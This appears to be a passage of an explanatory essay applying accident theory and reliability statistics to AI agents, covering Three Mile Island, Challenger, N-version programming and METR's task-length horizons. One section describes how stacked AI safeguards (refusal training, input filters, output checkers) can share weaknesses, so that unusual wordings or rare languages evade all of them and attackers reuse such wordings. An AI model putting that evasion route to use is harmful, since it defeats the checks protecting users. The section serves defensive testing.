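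Perrow's last premise is that the remedies conflict. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because the response has to be immediate and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. If the system is also complex, operators need local discretion, because only those closest to the equipment can make sense of small, unexpected interactions. Perrow thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to be both centralised and decentralised. He concludes that society should abandon complex, tightly coupled systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

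These premises show that a normal accident can happen, but not how often. Suppose that each plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident each year. Over 40 years, a single plant would have a 0.4 per cent chance of an accident, while the chance of at least one among 400 plants would be about 80 per cent. "Inevitable" is therefore a claim about many systems over long periods. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites a similar objection by Shrivastava and colleagues that an inevitable accident hardly matters in practice if it is likely to take far longer to happen than the system will be in use.

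Catastrophes are rarer still, as Perrow himself points out. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the US over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None caused a comparable disaster, because a catastrophe also requires conditions such as the wrong wind direction and a crowd nearby with no warning.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

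In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser regulates the pressure around the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, gives a preliminary timeline of events.

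At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure around the core rose, and within six seconds a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor shut itself down a few seconds later. By 15 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open, and the water that cooled the core began to escape as steam. Backup pumps for the steam generators had started, but no water got through because workers had left two valves closed after a routine test. Operators did not open them until eight minutes into the accident.

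The control room showed the relief valve as closed. Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that an indicator for the valve was added after it had failed once before at this reactor. But the indicator showed only whether the control system had signaled the valve to close, not whether it had closed.

After two minutes, emergency pumps automatically began injecting water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser. They had no gauge for the level in the core, so they assumed the core was covered too, but pockets of steam had formed elsewhere in the system. They feared that the pressuriser would fill, which could damage the plant, so they stopped one emergency pump after about four and a half minutes and another after ten and a half. They later turned off the main coolant pumps, which had started to vibrate as the pressure fell. The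 core began to heat up soon afterwards. Nobody closed off the leaking valve for more than two hours, and Perrow credits the insight of someone who had just arrived with preventing the whole core from melting.

More than half of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted. Yet the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the 2 million people in the area received an average extra radiation dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects. The accident was serious, but the building around the reactor kept it from becoming a catastrophe.

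Perrow counts four failures, any one of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. He argues that they could not have understood the combination in time, because their instruments gave misleading readings and their training covered only accidents that designers had anticipated. Cutting back the emergency water was the worst mistake, but it seemed safe given the readings they had.

### How an added safeguard can add risk

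The valve indicator was a safety improvement, but it gave operators a false reason to rule out the real cause. Other protections at Three Mile Island also made the accident harder to manage. So many alarms sounded that the operators had to turn some of them off. Staff did not trust one backup system because its seals and valves might leak, and this contributed to a decision to vent radioactive gas. A company official was reluctant to recommend a gauge for the water level in the core, arguing that it would increase other problems. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system also helped cause the 1986 meltdown at Chernobyl.

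The political scientist Scott Sagan has described three ways backups can make a system less safe. Backups add complexity, can lead each worker to assume that somebody else is keeping watch, and can encourage managers to run the system faster because it seems safer.

Beyond a certain number, adding safeguards can make accidents more likely. Suppose that a dangerous fault occurs once a year, that each safeguard independently misses it one time in 100, and that each safeguard also has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of causing an accident. With one safeguard, the yearly risk is about 1.05 per cent. A second reduces it to 0.11 per cent, but a third raises it to 0.15 per cent, because it causes more accidents than it prevents. These numbers are invented, and in many real systems another safeguard would still help. Safeguards that share a weakness, as the two reference units on Ariane 5 did, help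 less than the independent ones in this example.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. They examined US Navy aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts suggested counting an organisation as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

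Karl Weick and his colleagues later described the habits such organisations share. Their members treat small anomalies as symptoms of a larger problem, distrust simple explanations, and rehearse what to do when something goes wrong. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, regardless of rank. This is the researchers' answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that these organisations decentralise decisions but centralise goals and attitudes to safety, so people who act on their own still act consistently.

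Perrow's own argument can explain one of these successes. He writes that air traffic control was more tightly coupled until rules on separation and narrow routes gave controllers more room for error. If so, a change in the system's structure contributed to its safety, along with the skill of its staff. Aircraft carriers are harder for him to explain this way, because flight-deck crews have only seconds to act.

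Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. This was a demanding test of the high-reliability theory, because few organisations have stronger reasons to avoid an accident. Perrow reports that Sagan found the theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and units with interests to protect sometimes failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of software in military accidents, describes the strange combination of events behind a false alert in 1979. Data from a training tape entered the missile-warning computers at the same time as a circuit briefly failed in a ground station, and the United States began preparing to retaliate.

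No false alarm started a nuclear war, and no American nuclear weapon detonated by accident. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, attributes this mostly to very conservative engineering. The near misses Sagan describes are good evidence that a strong motive and strict discipline do not prevent dangerous combinations of failures, but weaker evidence that such combinations must end in disaster.

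The later history of nuclear power also somewhat favours the high-reliability researchers. In 1981, Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American plants before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more within five years. His forecast is hard to check because it included near accidents, but the NRC still ranks Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power. After the accident, the NRC required better training, control rooms and equipment, and placed at least two resident inspectors at every plant. By 2001, Perrow himself accepted that people might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

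Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that both theories can be right about the same organisation at different times. Its staff may begin with strict procedures and a good safety record. The good record then makes them complacent, and they gradually take shortcuts that save time and seem harmless. When an emergency suddenly requires close coordination, they can no longer provide it. On this view, a high-reliability organisation has to keep guarding against the complacency and shortcuts that follow from a good record.

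### Dangers that people already knew about

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that people usually knew about the dangers behind major accidents but failed to act on them. Kroll and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They hold that Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger could have been foreseen.

Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch in January 1986 because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. A few engineers had repeatedly warned that launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for raised the risk of failure, but pressure at NASA and its contractor outweighed their warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called what had happened at NASA the "normalization of deviance". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) defines this as a gradual process in which people come to treat breaches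 of safety norms as normal because the breaches have repeatedly not led to disaster. At NASA, each successful flight with damaged seals made the next one seem more acceptable, although it showed only that the damage had not yet been fatal.

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down. According to Kroll and colleagues, commercial pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities related to this system. The company told regulators that the system's good performance on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the 737 MAX version worked differently in important ways, and Boeing did not explain the differences to pilots. After two fatal crashes, regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. Like the engineers of Ariane 5, Boeing had relied on a component's record in a different vehicle, but it also had a financial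 reason not to examine the system closely.

Schedule pressure can affect even a programme with an excellent record. Leveson counts no losses among the submarines covered by the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, while Kroll and colleagues count one, the USS Scorpion. Whichever count is right, the Navy knew how to do the safety-critical work the Scorpion needed, but before the loss it had cut that work from an overhaul to return the submarine to service sooner.

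Perrow agrees with much of this. He writes that Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl were not normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. He also thinks preventable accidents are far more common than normal ones. Kroll and colleagues cite Perrow when they argue that correctly working parts can together cause a disaster, and they give Chernobyl as an example. The two sides disagree more about how many accidents would remain if organisations heeded warnings than about whether organisations ignore them.

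Three Mile Island is the most important case for this disagreement because there had been warnings. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent capacity, so the core was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo recommending that the company warn every plant with this equipment. The memo passed slowly between departments until a manager, stopped at the water cooler, said, in effect, that there was no problem. The company sent the warning only after the Three Mile Island accident.

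Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. American plants were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and the manager's office was busy with matters that seemed more urgent. Investigators rarely look at the many plants that had the same warning signs and no accident. The memo's advice was also not obviously right. Experts at the company worried that following it would overfill the pressuriser. When another plant followed the new instructions several months after the accident, they proved dangerous and had to be changed again.

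This is a good reply for most of the 2,000 reports, because hindsight makes some warnings look clearer than they were. It is less convincing for the memo, which described a real event on the same kind of reactor and identified the operators' mistake. It fails for Challenger, where the engineers' warning was specific and reached managers at the contractor and at NASA before the launch, although those managers did not pass it on to the officials who made the final decision.

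### The gap between developers and users

*Machine Failing* explains accidents involving military software by looking at how the software is developed, because many of the important decisions are made years before a system enters service. Studies based on Perrow or on high-reliability research usually examine systems already in use. *Machine Failing* cites research on military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made in the first stage, when planners develop the concept. In the United States, contractors then write most of the software, and its operators often first see it when major changes have become too expensive.

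In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which struck a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran, making its tracking of incoming missiles less precise. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they expected operators to restart the computer more often. *Machine Failing* argues that this was not a normal accident, since people understood the cause, and that a better safety culture in the Army would not have prevented it. The operators lacked the specialists' knowledge of the software, and the specialists were unaware of how it was used in the field.

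The study examines three accidents and one success. The success was the software that the US Air Force used during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which its developers had improved in short cycles with help from users. Four chosen cases can show that this gap causes accidents, but not how often it does. The Dhahran case also fits the argument made by Hopkins and by Kroll and colleagues quite well, since specialists knew about the fault but underestimated it.

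*Machine Failing* recommends building software in short cycles so that users can expose problems early. Leveson strongly opposes this for systems where mistakes could be disastrous, and wants engineers to write careful requirements first. She calls it nonsensical to assume that they must build something before they can know what it needs to do. The two proposals are easier to combine than this disagreement suggests, because users can help write the requirements. But no amount of planning will reveal every way people will use a product, and waiting to learn from use is dangerous if the first serious mistake could kill people.

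### What these accounts predict for AI

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy conclude in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that Perrow's theory applies to AI and that a normal accident is only a matter of time. They argue that AI systems are already highly complex and that, as they spread, different algorithms will interact directly and become tightly coupled. An AI governance expert quoted in *Machine Failing* expects the problem to be especially severe in military uses of AI.

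Williams and Yampolskiy give an older example of how a more adaptive machine can fail in a new way. An adaptive controller adjusts itself by estimating how the equipment under its control responds. If conditions stay calm for a long time, the information it receives varies too little for it to estimate correctly, and its settings slowly drift until it suddenly begins to oscillate. The oscillation provides the missing variation, so the controller corrects itself and becomes stable again. Operators who don't know about this effect see a machine that worked well for months, failed without an obvious cause and then recovered. A simple thermostat cannot fail this way because it does not adapt.

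Williams and Yampolskiy also apply Perrow's point about safeguards to software that explains an AI system's behaviour. In one experiment, a module described a simulated household robot's failures with about 90 per cent accuracy and helped inexperienced users correct them. But a wrong explanation can delay the right diagnosis, as conflicting gauges did at Three Mile Island. They still see good reason to add explanations, provided users know when to doubt them or the errors stay within limits.

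If Perrow is right about AI, we should expect accidents even when every model and tool does roughly what its makers intended, and we should expect extra filters or monitoring programs to contribute to some of them. The high-reliability researchers would expect accident rates to differ widely between developers, depending on whether staff investigate small anomalies and have the authority to stop work. But their best examples may not transfer easily to AI, because aircraft carrier crews practise the same operations for years on equipment that changes slowly, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

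Kroll and colleagues would expect accident investigators to find that someone had known of the danger beforehand. They describe AI companies that reward product releases, give safety reviewers no power to veto them and deploy unfinished products as infrastructure. The argument in *Machine Failing* suggests that accidents will occur when customers use a model in ways its developers assumed they would not. This is a particular danger for general-purpose systems because their developers cannot consult every kind of user.

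More than one of these predictions could come true, even in the same accident. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know whether someone gave a specific warning and whether it reached a person able to act on it. Finding no specific warning after a careful search would support Perrow. A vague memo would prove little, because a large company is likely to have one about almost anything.

### Whether AI agents are tightly coupled

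Much of Perrow's case depends on tight coupling, so it is not enough to say that AI systems interact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone applying his theory to a particular use of AI must describe the relevant interactions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends traditional risk management where causes form a simple chain, but methods that analyse the whole system where feedback and unforeseen interactions matter.

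AI agents that share tools and networks clearly meet several of Perrow's criteria for complexity. Agents built on the same model may share its faults, one agent's output can become another's input, and human supervisors often have to rely on logs and summaries. Nobody fully understands the rules that a trained model follows. On coupling, the answer is mixed:

| Perrow's signs of tight coupling | AI agents that share tools and networks |
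|---|---|
| Work cannot wait | Depends on the task: a report can wait, but a cyberattack or a market may not |
| Steps must follow a fixed order | Mostly no: agents can often rearrange their steps |
| Only one method will achieve the goal | Mostly no: agents can try another tool or route |
| Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack | Computing power can be added, but expert human reviewers are scarcer |
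| Buffers exist only where designers put them | Mostly yes: software passes errors on without the delays of human paperwork |
| Substitutes are limited | Depends on whether the replacement model shares the same fault |

An agent that drafts documents for a person to check is loosely coupled, while a group of agents that can change live software, move money or reconfigure a network without waiting for anyone is tightly coupled. Even without AI, computer networks can spread a fault very quickly. Kroll and colleagues mention that in 2024 a faulty update to a widely used security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

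Bianchi and colleagues are therefore predicting what developers will build, as well as making a claim about the technology. They may be right, since an agent that doesn't have to wait for people is cheaper and faster. But developers could choose to make agents wait, which would loosen the coupling.

The flexibility of agents is harder to classify. Perrow counts alternative methods as a sign of loose coupling, because they give people a way round a failure. But a system that chooses its own alternative may also surprise them. Leveson describes a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front of him, as instructed, and tried to fire a dummy missile as a test. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a missile with a clearer path instead, and that missile was live. No part failed and the pilot made no error. One broken tool is less likely to stop an agent that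 has many ways to complete a task, but engineers have more combinations to consider.

### Simplicity and what it costs

Leveson studies the same kind of accident as Perrow but is more confident that engineers can prevent it. She argues that the most successful complex systems of the past kept their critical parts simple. To prevent nuclear bombs from detonating by accident, engineers used simple mechanical devices instead of software. They isolated the detonators from stray energy, required a signal that an accident was very unlikely to produce, and designed the bombs to become inoperable if severely damaged. Several bombs were involved in accidents, including plane crashes at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, but none produced a nuclear explosion.

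Simplicity doesn't always reduce capability. Perrow notes that the jet engine is less complex than the piston engine it replaced, yet it made airliners faster. This helps explain how aviation became much safer while its use grew, even though Perrow lists aircraft among the systems prone to normal accidents.

Often, however, making a system safer does make it perform less well. Babcock & Wilcox's reactors could keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved their owners expensive interruptions but made the reactors depend more on the relief valve. After Three Mile Island, the company changed the design so that the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did. The company's steam generators could also boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other companies' designs. Perrow similarly compares American reactors with Canadian ones, which were reportedly more forgiving but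 far less efficient.

Leveson sees two ways to avoid accidents caused by unforeseen interactions. Engineers can simplify a system so much that it may no longer achieve its purpose, which leaders are unlikely to accept. Or they can remove as much complexity as is practical and use more powerful methods to analyse the rest. She favours the second and has developed one such method, STPA. Engineers using it start with the losses they want to avoid, then work out which commands could cause them and in what circumstances.

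The US Missile Defense Agency used STPA in 2005 to look for ways its new system might launch an interceptor by mistake. Because the real design is secret, the analysts published their findings using a fictional version. In one scenario, operators had switched off all the settings that determined when the software would stop treating a detected object as active. If someone then entered "Weapons Free" by mistake, the software would immediately enable firing, even with no threat present and every component working as its designers intended.

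This weakens Perrow's claim that such interactions cannot be anticipated, because analysts found several before any of them caused an accident. It does not refute him, since nobody knows how many they missed. The method also requires engineers to describe what each part will do in each situation, which they can do much better for a fire-control computer than for a trained model. Leveson's own advice is to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, because she thinks engineers have no adequate way to show that it is trustworthy. AI models have become far more capable since she wrote this in 2019, but her objection concerns the evidence for trusting them, not their performance.

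Elsewhere, developers can simplify the system around a model. They can give an agent a short list of tools, prevent it from sharing memory or passwords with other agents, and require a person to approve its actions. Each measure makes the agent less useful, but developers can preserve most of its speed by requiring approval only for actions that nobody can undo. If a person takes one minute to approve each of a task's 200 actions, the approvals add three hours and 20 minutes. If only five of those actions are irreversible, approving just those adds five minutes.

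Approval is a weaker protection than it looks, however. Kroll and colleagues point out that people who watch over an automated system tend to become complacent and lose track of what it is doing. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman crossing the road with a bicycle and killed her, and the safety driver did not intervene in time. A physical or software barrier that blocks a dangerous action, as the Therac-20's interlocks did, does not depend on anyone's attention. But a barrier can block only actions that its designers have identified as dangerous, and the more varied an agent's work is, the harder it is to list them all.

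## How much reliability can be demonstrated before use

Barriers and simpler designs limit the harm an AI system can do, but someone still has to decide whether it is reliable enough to release. For an airliner's flight controls or an agent that moves money, the acceptable failure rate may be so low that no practical test can show whether the system meets it.

### How small failure rates add up

An AI agent working on a long task may take hundreds or thousands of steps, such as opening a file, running a command or filling in a form. Suppose that each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, that steps fail independently, and that any failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is 0.999^n, which is 99 per cent for 10 steps and 90 per cent for 100, but only 37 per cent for 1,000. To complete 1,000 steps 99 per cent of the time, the agent can fail on only about one step in 100,000,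 which is a hundredth of the failure rate assumed here.

Agents can recover from mistakes, which can greatly raise their success rate on long tasks. If an agent makes a mistake on one step in 1,000, and any unrepaired mistake ruins the task, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps if it repairs none of its mistakes. That chance rises to 90 per cent if it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, and to 99 per cent if it repairs 99 out of 100. Good error correction can therefore make up for imperfect steps, provided that the mistakes can be undone, which is true of a faulty line of code but not of a sent email.

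Mistakes may also cluster. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may get most of the later steps wrong. For the same average failure rate per step, clustering leaves more runs with no mistakes, so a simple calculation that assumes steps fail independently can underestimate how often this happens.

### How long a test would have to run

A system that never fails during a test may still fail later. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1−p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. An agent that completes 300 tasks in a row probably fails on fewer than one in 100. To show that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000, testers would need 3,000 successes in a row. If the agent failed once, testers would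 need about 474 tasks instead of 300 to support the one-in-100 claim.

Aviation regulators demand far greater reliability. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for equipment on civil airliners. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years on one machine. The limit is more reasonable than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose equipment just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

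In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli (1993), reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Ten thousand copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

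Computing has become much cheaper since then. A million simulated copies could get through 3 billion hours in 125 days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their argument and agree that simulation has made very long tests feasible. But they say other doubts then limit what a test can prove, such as whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the results is correct. Simulating Ariane 4's trajectory a million times would never have revealed the error that destroyed Ariane 5. The work of AI agents can also be hard to mark, because a program can check whether code runs much more easily than whether a legal summary is accurate.

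Testers usually repair the faults they find, and Butler and Finelli used the resulting rate of improvement in six programs to predict how long it would take to meet the one-in-a-billion target. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after testers removed its first bug but on only 0.08 per cent after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

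Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so repairing each one improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command and control system whose average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, so the earlier tests no longer fully apply. This is a particular problem for trained models, and engineers must gather much of the evidence again for a new model.

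Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, and that knowledge can strengthen the evidence from the test. Littlewood and Strigini therefore calculate how much a test should change someone's beliefs. For an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀+t). A thousand hours without failure gives a 50 per cent chance of another thousand, but only a 9 per cent chance of another 10,000. To claim much higher reliability, an observer must have had good reason to trust the program before the test.

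The record of the company or method that produced the program might provide such a reason. But if ten projects out of ten have succeeded, the same kind of calculation gives the eleventh a 92 per cent chance of success, far short of near-certainty. The eleventh project may also differ from the others in important ways, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

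### What certifiers rely on instead

Airliners depend on complex software, but their certifiers set no numerical failure rate for it because they concluded that nobody could estimate such rates with enough confidence. Instead, developers have to follow prescribed practices and document their work. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini took this approach to mean that, since nobody can prove the required reliability, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They later acknowledged that some people considered this interpretation a caricature.

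The record of modern airliners is strong evidence that such software can be reliable. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that even if engineers build an extremely reliable system, they will not know that they have done so until it has been in use for a very long time. Their argument is a reason to doubt a developer who claims, before release, that a new system will almost never cause a disaster, though not a reason to think that reliable AI is impossible.

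Littlewood and Strigini also describe how to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Testers can demonstrate that rate with about 30,000 successful trials. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend small changes to trusted designs, and simple safety functions kept apart from the main program.

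Regulators and buyers have not always accepted such modest figures. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands. Twenty years earlier, the figure for the Sizewell B reactor had been one in 10 million. They did not believe that one numerical limit applies to all software, because engineers can justify a stronger claim for a shutdown program of a few lines than for an air traffic control network. But they found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

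Trained models are harder to certify by good practice, because much of that practice is checking software against a specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares the 5 per cent error rate that counts as excellent on the image-recognition test ImageNet with the one-in-a-billion failure rates that critical subsystems can require. The report calls this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is rough, since one misread image need not cause an accident. A driverless car takes many images of the same pedestrian and can slow down when it is unsure. The National Academies likewise conclude that engineers should design the whole system to allow for errors in perception.

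A lower standard may also be good enough if a system replaces something dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk because human surgeons make mistakes. The same reasoning applies to Waymo's cars. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so a company can show within a few million miles of driving that its cars do better.

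### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers can reach a very low failure rate by combining safeguards that they can test individually, provided the safeguards rarely fail for the same reason. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 1 per cent of dangerous cases. If they fail independently, all three miss the same case only once in a million. But if a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that defeats all three, they miss together about once in 1,000 cases, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. Ariane 5 was an extreme case, because its backup unit was identical to the main one and had the same fault.

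Programmers have tried to avoid this by writing several versions of the same program and letting them vote, a method called N-version programming. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested its central assumption, that programs developed independently also fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, versions failed together so much more often than they would have if their failures were independent that the researchers could reject the assumption with 99 per cent confidence. Other experiments confirmed the result, and a follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), *Analysis of faults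 in an N-version software experiment*, again reported many more joint failures than expected, even though the individual versions were extremely reliable.

Versions of a program can fail together even when their programmers don't make the same mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 99 per cent of inputs are so easy that no version fails on them, and that each version has a 10 per cent chance of failing on the rest. A single version then fails on one input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on one in 10,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their failures were unrelated, because both fail only on the hard 1 per cent.

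Having several versions still helps. In this example, the two versions fail together a tenth as often as a single version fails. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments also found an improvement, though a much smaller one than if the versions had failed independently. Engineers are mistaken when they multiply the individual failure rates and treat the result as the pair's proven failure rate.

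Engineers also can't easily test whether software versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for a century and probably still see no joint failure. An experiment can therefore reveal strong dependence but can't show that extremely reliable versions are independent.

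*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that the cost of writing several versions of a program used to be a major obstacle to the method, and that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, it may misread the specification in the same way each time. Using different models could reduce this risk, though they may have learned from much of the same text, and none of them can correct an error in the specification itself.

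The safeguards around an AI model can share weaknesses too. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, put a filter on what users type and use another model to check the answers. If all three learned from similar examples, a request with unusual wording or in a rare language could get past all of them. Testers could look for this by counting how often the safeguards all miss the same request. If they found no joint misses among 3,000 varied dangerous requests, the rate of joint misses would probably be below one in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million such requests with no joint misses.

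Even that result would apply only to requests like those in the test, and attackers look for the exceptions. The National Academies describe an alteration invisible to the human eye that made an image model label a school bus as an ostrich. Someone who finds a wording that defeats every safeguard can reuse and share it, so the average miss rate is a poor measure of how well the system resists a determined attacker. Safeguards of different kinds should help more, because a filter and a limit on what an agent can do are less likely to fail for the same reason than two filters are.

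### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has made the best-known attempt to relate AI agents' success to the length of a task. Its researchers collected tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and related fields, and measured the length of each by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time.

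Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of METR's results. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by the time a person would need. If the agent's 50 per cent horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task and a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task.

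The formula also predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 0.32h, a 90 per cent horizon of about h/7 and a 99 per cent horizon of about h/69. Each further nine, starting with 99.9 per cent, divides the horizon by ten. An agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would therefore complete tasks of only about 14 minutes with 99 per cent reliability.

We would expect a constant failure rate if a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed and the agent rarely recovers from a mistake. Ord found that his formula fitted METR's data about as well as the more complicated curve METR had used, although he did not test this formally. The formula did not fit the results of the people METR tested. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. From this, the formula predicts a success rate of 0.4 per cent on 12-hour tasks, but they achieved more than 20 per cent. People may be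 better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes. The difference may also come from combining the results of people with different abilities, since the more able ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

### Why the 80 per cent horizons fall short

METR's estimates for three of Anthropic's Claude models are all below Ord's predictions at 80 per cent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's original ones.

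| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ord's prediction for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 h 9 min |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the difference between the predicted and measured 80 per cent horizons is within the margin of error. For Opus 4.5, the measured horizon is less than a third of the prediction. METR gives only a minimum for Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon, because METR's tasks are too short to measure longer horizons reliably. If the true figure is higher, the prediction rises too, and the shortfall is larger than the table shows. An agent that must succeed four times out of five therefore needs much shorter tasks than its 50 per cent horizon implies, and shorter ones than Ord's formula predicts.

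One possible explanation is that agents fail most often near the start of a task. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, agents do worse on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, because short tasks consist mostly of the riskiest period. By February 2026, Ord had abandoned the constant rate for this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. This followed an analysis by Fergus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with an extra number describing how the failure rate changes. A value of 1 means the rate is constant, and a lower value means it falls. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

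But tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, and this can produce the same curve. Suppose that an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 24 hours on the other half. Its 50 per cent horizon across all tasks is about 3 hours 24 minutes, from which Ord's formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 66 minutes. The true figure is 41 minutes, because the hard tasks cause many failures even when they are short. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that METR's curve alone, however precisely measured, cannot show that failure rates fall within a task. Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper that differences in difficulty could produce the curve.

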